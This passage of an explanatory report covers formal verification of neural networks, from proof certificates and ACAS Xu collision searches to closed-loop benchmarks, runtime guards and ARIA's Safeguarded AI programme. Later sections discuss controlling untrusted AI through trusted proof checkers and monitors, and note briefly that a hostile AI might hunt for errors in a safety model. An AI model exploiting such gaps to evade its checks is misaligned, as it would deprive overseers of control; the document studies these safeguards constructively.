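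The extra detail makes the files very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps, which cut file size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent on average. Producing certificates also makes the verifier slower and increases its memory use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the verifier may also have to switch off optimisations that the certificate format doesn't support.

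The smaller certificates leave more work to the solver, so the solver must be correct. The new checker uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use for some of their work. An error in Gurobi could therefore affect both the proof and the check. Running a second solver would reduce this risk.

Developers can also prove the checker correct. Researchers have written a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a system that combines a programming language with a prover. But even formally verified code can give wrong results if its model of the network is inaccurate, as Murray's false certificates show. Murray used AI tools to prove the theory behind the new method in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

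VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proved properties, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

### What to ask for before accepting a result

- The network file, the property file and the code that prepares the inputs, so that somebody else can repeat the run.
- The verifier's version and settings, and its results on tasks with known answers that use the same types of layer.
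- For each refuted property, the counterexample and the output that the deployed program gives for it.
- For each proved property, a certificate and the name of the checker that accepted it. If the verifier can't produce certificates, a proof from a second verifier is the next best thing, but the two should share little code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute bounds with the same library, so a bug there could mislead both.
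- The deployed program's number format, hardware and software libraries, and whether it always adds numbers in the same order.
- The margin by which each property holds, next to a proved bound on the rounding error. Comparing outputs on a few thousand inputs is useful evidence but doesn't give such a bound.
- The origin of the weights, and a checksum showing that the deployed file is the one the team verified.
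- The number of properties that the verifier left undecided, and which ones they were.

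## From a proved component to a safe system

A checked certificate shows that a network has the proved property, but the network is only one part of a system. In ACAS Xu, the network gives new advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the inputs for the next piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence, but each of the ten properties that researchers usually check on these networks concerns a single piece of advice.

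### Collisions that the network properties allow

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice never collides with another. Their model's assumptions favor the system. Sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed, follows all advice immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. A collision means that they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

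Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Many similar situations then give a network exactly the same input, so running it once determines the advice for all of them. The search works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups, each covering a small range of positions, speeds and headings.
2. For one group, calculate where the aircraft could have been a second earlier.
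3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier situations, and keep those where the advice leads to the collision.
4. Repeat with the situations that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this group of collisions. If the aircraft are now out of range of each other, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
5. Replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

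The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one of them, an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu aircraft flies at 114:

| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right |
| 30 | 31,859 | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right |

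If neither aircraft had turned, they would have missed each other by about 4,260 feet, based on their starting positions and speeds. The advice turned the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path.

In another encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. Checking a relational property that requires the same advice at both ends might have exposed the fault without a model of flight.

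Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs when the ACAS Xu aircraft are restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes but covers only the system with rounding, so a team that wants the guarantee has to deploy that version. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so the check could miss a collision. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

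They also simulated random encounters. On average, about 17 of every 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision, typically between a slow ACAS Xu aircraft and a fast intruder. The fastest ACAS Xu aircraft to collide in 150 million such simulations was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. These results show that the networks don't always prevent a collision, even under ideal conditions. They don't show how often the prototype would cause accidents, because real encounters aren't uniformly random.

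### Following the loop forwards

Analysing a controller together with the system it controls is called *closed-loop analysis*. Most tools for it start from the initial situation and work forwards:

1. Take a set that contains every possible initial state, for example all the positions and speeds at which a car might start.
2. Bound the controller's output over that set.
3. Calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach before the controller's next decision.
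4. Check whether the system could enter an unsafe state on the way.
5. Repeat from the new set.

These sets include every state the system can reach during the period covered, and possibly others, so the system is safe for that period if none of them contains an unsafe state.

Every step can add states that never occur, and these errors can grow quickly. Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane, with x between −1 and 1, and every second the controller moves it by −0.5x. Each step halves the distance, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the middle. Interval arithmetic gives a correction between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to x gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5, because the calculation ignores the fact that the correction always points towards the middle. After ten steps, the computed range is −57.7 to 57.7 metres.

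Linear bounds keep this relation. If the verifier can prove that the correction is within 0.1 of −0.5x, the new distance is at most half the old one plus 0.1. The bound falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.4, and levels off at 0.2. It levels off because the controller halves the existing error at each step. In a system that doubles every deviation, an error of 0.1 per step would add up to about 102 metres after ten steps, even from an exactly known starting point.

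### What the tools could prove in 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks for neural controllers. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no system has more than 12 state variables, the numbers that describe its current state. The table shows six of the tasks:

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Decisions | Result |
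|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drive to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
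| The same, after training on sets of states | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | No tool settled it |

The two robot controllers show how much training affects how hard a controller is to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one, trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 pieces for the first and only 25 for the second.

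In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target through a nonlinear formula, which Sasaki and colleagues consider the main difficulty. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but the sets CORA computed grew too large to solve the task. CORA also failed to verify that a controller could balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds. The controller decides every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was reduced to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original region.

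Even the solved tasks are narrow. In the braking task, the car behind starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the proof covers five seconds. The tools could settle nearly the same tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

Changes to the model can also reverse a verdict. One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second stays clear of the intruder for ten seconds if the pilot is assumed to always choose the middle permitted acceleration. Both tools found a violation if the pilot is assumed to always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. In another benchmark, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth,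 immrax, models the output as changing continuously, and under that assumption the controller fails.

### Contracts between the parts

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes such assumptions explicit. Each part of a system has a contract that states what the part guarantees if its assumptions hold. To prove something about the whole system, engineers show that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others.

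In the boiler from the first section, suppose the sensor's reading is always within 1 °C of the true temperature. The controller never requests an opening above 10 percent for readings from 90 to 120 °C, and the valve never opens more than 1 percentage point further than requested. These contracts guarantee an opening of at most 11 percent, but only for true temperatures from 91 to 119 °C. At a true temperature of 90.5 °C, the sensor might show 89.5 °C, which the controller's contract doesn't cover. To cover true temperatures from 90 °C, engineers have to prove the controller's property for readings from 89 °C.

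Reasoning about a control loop can become circular. The controller may rely on the temperature rising slowly, which depends on the controller keeping the valve nearly closed. Engineers avoid this circularity by proving that the contracts hold at the start, and that if they have held so far, they also hold at the next step.

Some parts have no usable contract. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers can define safety for the whole car but not correctness for the network that recognises objects. The paper describes methods that try to derive suitable contracts automatically. A contract for the recognition network might require it to report every obstacle within 50 metres. That contract would be enough for a proof about the braking, but somebody would still have to find out whether the network satisfies it.

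### Guarding a controller that nobody can verify

If the controller is too complex to verify, engineers can add a *guard*, a simple program that watches the system and switches to a backup controller before the situation becomes dangerous. They then have to prove only that the guard and the backup keep the system safe whatever the main controller does.

Suppose a neural network drives a car at up to 20 metres per second, and the guard checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop from full speed. It can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the guard has to brake whenever the distance is below 42 metres. This rule is simple enough to prove by hand.

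The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still, the distance reading is right, the check runs on time and the brakes work as specified. On a wet road where the car slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop. If it starts braking 40 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. If the sensor can overestimate the distance by 3 metres, the threshold has to rise from 42 to 45 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car should also monitor whether the assumptions of its main system still hold, and that its backup should rely on weaker assumptions.

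A guard can also make the system less useful. With a fixed limit of 42 metres, the car could never park. The guard can instead calculate the limit from the current speed, which gives 3 metres at 5 metres per second. However, each refinement to the rule adds to what must be proved.

Guards work only if a safe action exists. For a car, that action is usually stopping. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and as Bak and Tran note, a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision can defeat any advice ACAS Xu gives.

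### Combining proofs with tests

An *assurance case* is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the guarded car, a proof could show that the braking rule works under its assumptions. Track tests would measure the brakes on wet and dry roads, and recorded drives would show how far off the distance sensor can be. If the tests measure a braking rate of 4 instead of the 5 assumed in the proof, the team has to repeat the proof with the new number.

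The 2023 report ForMuLA, by the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, explored using proofs as evidence. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. The robustness and monotonicity properties described earlier suit this approach because a proof can cover small changes in the sensor readings that no test set could exhaust. Neither property shows that the estimate is right, so the safety case also needs measurements from parts that wore out.

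Hidden assumptions can do the most harm when assurance cases combine failure rates, as they often do. Suppose a car has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss one pedestrian in a million. But if half of each detector's misses happen in fog that blinds both, they both miss at least one pedestrian in 2,000. A proof that the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian would be correct in both cases.

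If a self-driving car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a car probably fails less than once per million miles, which is too optimistic. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of a perfect test. They add that even a valid limit can stop holding, for example if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

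### Can guarantees cover advanced AI?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems that could cause catastrophes. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Bak and Tran's study has the same structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and the 500-foot limit as the specification.

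The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Scale | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | 1: the opinions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in any context |
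| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough, but a high verifier level means little by itself. For example, a proof of local robustness reaches level 9 on the verifier scale but has a very limited specification and no world model.

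Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is valid but becomes very weak over long periods. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 percent after a day and practically zero after a year. A guarantee of 99 percent for a year would require ε to be about 3 in 10 billion. The real risk could be much lower, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that.

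They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check its plans. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way the AI could do harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then test and correct them. But that doesn't make the assumptions true, or the resulting guarantee strong.

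### What Dickson's objections rule out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. In his example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a proof about the code does not address the rest.

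Dickson's case is strongest where the specification depends on biology. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, a verifier would need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion. The simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of a body, and a project at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data from a millionth of a human brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly points out that scientists don't even know what all human DNA does.

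A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is much easier, since the machine can compare each order with a list. However, the same paper also proposes an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to this broader proposal. The narrower one is feasible but doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

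He is less convincing when he treats the proposal as demanding a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of harm, and even an estimate of such a bound. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand, but they can rely on a good model with a safety margin. The comparison is limited because an attacker or a hostile AI, unlike a river, might look for errors in the model.

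Dickson accepts that AI may help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help enough with models and measurements. The AI refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows how far AI has come at finding proofs, but it isn't evidence that AI can measure a human body, so his objection about models and measurements still holds.

He also asks how a customer would know that a proof applies to the actual machine. A customer using a chatbot on a company's server can't see the weights or the hardware. A checksum helps an inspector with access to the server, but not a customer who only receives the chatbot's answers.

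### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replies to Dickson that engineers can design new systems for verification instead of trying to verify the ones they already have. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a simple program or control policy, along with a proof that it is safe. A small, trusted checker would then check the proof, and the program could act in a dangerous setting only if the proof was valid.

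This approach doesn't require understanding the AI, and some practical evidence supports it. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components were designed for verification, and the property being verified was security, which engineers could define without modelling the weather or the pilot.

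The idea is less promising for tasks that no simple program can do, such as recognising a pedestrian or answering a medical question. Those tasks still need the untrusted network, perhaps behind a guard. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doubts that developers who limit themselves to it can compete with generally capable AI. It is also much harder to prove that a program harms nothing else than to prove that it resists attacks, because the proof needs a model of everything the program might affect, rather than just the program and what attackers can do to it.

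### How ARIA changed its plans

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop such guarantees. One team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

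In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for this phase went to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

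ARIA later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications too, although existing projects could finish. The original plan assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, which would make a restricted system with guarantees an attractive alternative. ARIA acknowledges on its *Safeguarded AI* page that this assumption turned out to be wrong. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director (he remains an adviser), adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

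The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. These include projects to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) argues that preventing software-based attacks would let defenders use their limited resources elsewhere.

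ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Still, the new focus is on systems whose rules engineers can write down and whose parts they can design, which is where both Dickson and Omohundro expect proofs to work. Ammann keeps physical control as a later goal, using a main controller with a monitor and a backup. She also lists as an open problem the question Dickson raised, of how outsiders can trust that a proof belongs to the system in front of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
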